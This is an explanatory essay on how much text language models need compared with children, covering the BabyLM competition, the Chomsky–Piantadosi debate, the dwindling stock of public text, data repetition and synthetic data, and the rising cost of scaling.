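Comparing the amount of language that models and children learn from is unfair to the models in one respect, because most of their training text teaches things no child knows, such as case law and organic chemistry. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Yian Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The models learned most of the grammatical features tested from 10 to 100 million words but needed far more to learn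 common-sense knowledge. A 12-year-old also has plenty of common sense, so the gap between children and models remains, but in knowledge of the world rather than grammar.

Children also see what people are talking about, hear their tone of voice, and can ask questions, so they have more than words to learn from. Sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn grammar well.

### Training on child-sized text

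The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the harder "strict-small" track. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want cheaper training methods and models useful for studying how children learn.

One of the competition's main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The 2023 winner, a variant of BERT trained on 100 million words, got about 85 per cent of the pairs right. Its overall score in the competition was higher than that of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Many entrants tried giving the model easy text first and harder text later, but this mostly didn't help.

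The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The organisers found that entries which used more compute tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same amount of text. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own simple models, which is some evidence against the idea that sight is what models are missing.

The rules have since limited entrants to ten passes through the text but, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, they don't limit compute. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for standard language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and it changed which words it hid during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*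 (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese alone.

These results are good evidence that a general learner can get most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but weaker evidence about how children do it. Ten passes through 100 million words is a billion words of practice, and a model that fills in hidden words can use the words that come after them. Also, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first collections resembled what children are exposed to, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

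Aditya Yedetore and colleagues ran a stricter test in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023). They trained LSTMs and transformers only on transcripts of speech to children, then had them form questions like the one about the barking dog. The networks predicted ordinary speech well, but their questions fitted the word-order rule better than the structural one, as Chomsky would have expected. In the same year, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the structural rule if training continued long after they had stopped improving on familiar kinds of sentence. This team used a small set of artificial sentences, so it isn't clear that real speech to children would have the same effect.

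### Piantadosi and his critics

In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that large models had learned grammar from text with no innate grammatical rules, which many linguists had considered impossible. He also argued that the models had separated grammar from what is likely to be said, because they could produce sentences that were grammatical but nonsensical, like Chomsky's line about colorless green ideas. He accepted that they trained on far more text than a child hears, and expected work like the BabyLM competition to narrow the gap.

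Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that this difference is the central issue, because the poverty of the stimulus is an argument about learning from little evidence. They also objected that behaving like a speaker doesn't make a system a theory of speakers. In another reply, Roni Katzir called the models poor theories of human language, partly because they don't explain why the world's languages share certain features.

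Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla also tested models on rarer constructions. English speakers accept "Which book did Ann buy and Bob read?" but not "Which book did Ann buy and Bob read the paper?" Models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn such patterns adequately. One improved a great deal when the researchers added examples to its training text. This suggests that the model could learn the pattern but ordinary text contained too few cases of it, which is almost exactly what Chomsky claimed.

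The other dispute is about Chomsky's charge that these models would learn an impossible language as readily as a real one. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by turning the BabyLM text into languages no people could plausibly speak. They shuffled the words in some, and in another they moved the marker on each verb exactly four words later. A small GPT-2 model learned ordinary English more easily than any of these, though the differences were slight for some of the counting rules. Imry Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, repeated the experiment in 2025 with more languages and more kinds of distortion, and found that in most cases the model learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. The first result seems to have depended on which impossible languages the researchers picked.

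A model trained on trillions of words can show that text contains enough information for a learner without inborn grammar to learn grammar. This matters because some of Chomsky's followers had denied it. Such a model can't show that the few million words a child hears each year would be enough. Only models trained on a similar amount of language can test that, and their failures don't prove that children have inborn grammar, since a better-designed general learner might succeed. On the present evidence, Piantadosi has refuted the strongest form of Chomsky's position, but the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge still holds for the rarer constructions.

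### How much text is left

Companies can ignore the gap between children and models as long as there is more text to collect. In the 2022 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026. They revised this in 2024 because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be about as useful and models could learn from the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training runs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

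A short calculation gives a similar date. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If compute for the largest models grows fourfold each year and the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, training sets will double every year. They would grow from 36 trillion tokens in 2025 to 288 trillion in 2028. Tripling the stock of text would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

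The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, still gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for when public text will run out. It also mentions leading researchers who say the good public text is already gone. Yang Hongxia of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University agrees with them. According to 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), she told a forum in September 2026 that scaling laws had not failed, and that people had stopped discussing them because there was no more public data to collect from the internet. She proposes merging thousands of specialised models, each trained on private local data. Her company, InfiX.ai, has an interest in the idea.

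Both positions may be right, because companies can't get all the text that exists. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2024, the websites behind more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in one widely used collection barred AI companies from using their text. New web pages are also a poorer source than before. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. Companies have responded by buying access, as Amazon did with the *New York Times* in May 2025.

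### Repeating text and generating it

The simplest way to make text go further is to use it again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out how much that helps. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, they found that the training is worth about as much as

U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

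tokens of fresh text. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times U |
| 16 | 10.6 times U |
| 40 | 15.2 times U |
| no limit | 16.4 times U |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text, but by the fortieth pass, another adds almost nothing. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their figure of 300 trillion tokens, so it can't be multiplied to account for repeated passes. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that computer code could fill up to half of the training set without harming the models' performance on ordinary language.

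Later work suggests that how often data can usefully be repeated depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well one can do with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. Penalising large weights about 30 times as heavily as normal prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.2 times as much data to match the combination of the two techniques taken to its limit. A single model an eighth of the size kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, and they project the same saving at larger sizes but have not demonstrated it.

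Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to restore text with many words hidden at once, can train on the same text about 100 times before repetition becomes much less useful. They need much more compute to do so. This trades compute for data, which makes sense when the supply of chips is growing faster than the supply of text.

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems write for training, has a more mixed record. If models train only on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs once in 10,000 documents and a model writes 10,000 new ones. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the next model can't learn it. Stanford HAI reports that keeping real text in the mixture can prevent model collapse.

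Mixing synthetic text with real text can also speed up learning. The best approach is to have a model rewrite real web pages, for instance as questions and answers. Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on data with about a third of such text could reach a given loss five to ten times as fast as with real text alone. But Stanford HAI notes that the finished models are no better than those trained on real text, and that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Synthetic text is more useful in the later stages of training, especially where a program can check the answers, because the checking adds information that the model did not have.

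Choosing training text more carefully also reduces how much is needed, though perhaps by less than supporters suggest. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It says the model performs comparably on several tests to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. But in Stanford HAI's chart of results on a mathematics examination, Olmo 3 scored 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scored 92.7 per cent, so the smaller model made three times as many mistakes.

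### Why each gain costs more

Data may become the limit sooner, but the scaling law itself implies that further gains require far more compute. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute and the exponent is the one Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

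Equal steps become dearer along the way. If the first model costs $1 million and prices stay the same, the bills are:

| Reducible loss, first model = 1 | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | $1 million |
| 0.9 | $8 million |
| 0.8 | $87 million |
| 0.7 | $1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | $27 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 trillion |

The compute needed to halve the loss depends heavily on the exponent, and Kaplan's exponent was too small because the curve had no floor. Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible loss, the part above the floor, so halving that part takes only about 90 times the compute. Each equal gain still takes more compute than the last, but the requirement grows much more slowly.

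The cost of training a model to a given level of performance also falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods have halved the compute needed every eight months. If that continues, 20 halvings would cut the cost a millionfold in a little over 13 years, and cheaper chips would shorten the wait. So even the steep version of the law would slow progress without stopping it, but progress would depend on continued invention, not on scale alone.

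Companies have so far been willing to pay for scaling. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Much of the money goes to running models for customers, and some is unrelated to AI. Even if all of it went into training and compute rose in proportion, the 80 per cent increase would cut the reducible loss by only about 3 per cent at a scaling exponent of 0.05, or about 9 per cent at 0.15.

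### The AI100 report and the case for going on

*AI Goes Mainstream*, the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), is the most authoritative statement that scaling is meeting its limits. The study, run from Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, co-author of the 2009 essay in praise of data. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is now running into shortages of data and compute, which is moving the leading work towards reasoning and towards compute used when a model answers (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

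Constantin reports that the panel thinks new high-quality data is scarce and compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more. It also concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because AI's economic effect does not yet show up in national statistics or in companies' returns.

The panel also writes that if the recent pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. It does not claim that progress will stop. Its members have reason to be cautious about forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced that Wooldridge's talk on the report would discuss why people inside the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

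Epoch AI makes the most detailed case that scaling can continue. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and the time that signals take to pass through a network, which sets a minimum length for each training step. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They thought electricity and chips would be the first limits reached.

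Figures published since then allow a rough check. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a run of that size lasting 100 days would need about 58 million of them. According to Stanford HAI, the world had computing capacity equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the total had been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenth of the world's capacity at the end of 2028 would be enough for the run. Epoch's date could still be feasible even if growth slowed considerably.

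Electricity would be harder to supply than the chips. AI data centres drew up to 29.6 gigawatts to run those 17.1 million chips, close to the peak demand of New York state. At the same efficiency, 58 million chips would need about 100 gigawatts. Chips have become about ten times as efficient in a decade. Five more years at that pace would cut the requirement to about 32 gigawatts, or a third of that if the run lasted 300 days. Companies would also need places to build data centres, and Constantin notes that American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

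The run might also need more text than exists. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, 2 × 10²⁹ operations would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on some 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the central estimate of the stock of text. Sevilla and colleagues expected images, video and synthetic data to supply the rest, and estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, which is a very wide range. Nobody has shown that models learn as much about reasoning from a token of video as from a token of good prose, so this is the weakest part of their case.

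Epoch asked how far companies could scale, while the AI100 panel's complaint is partly about whether further scaling is worthwhile for them. The evidence on the panel's question is changing quickly. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, but their spending on compute is growing too. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and still made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute.
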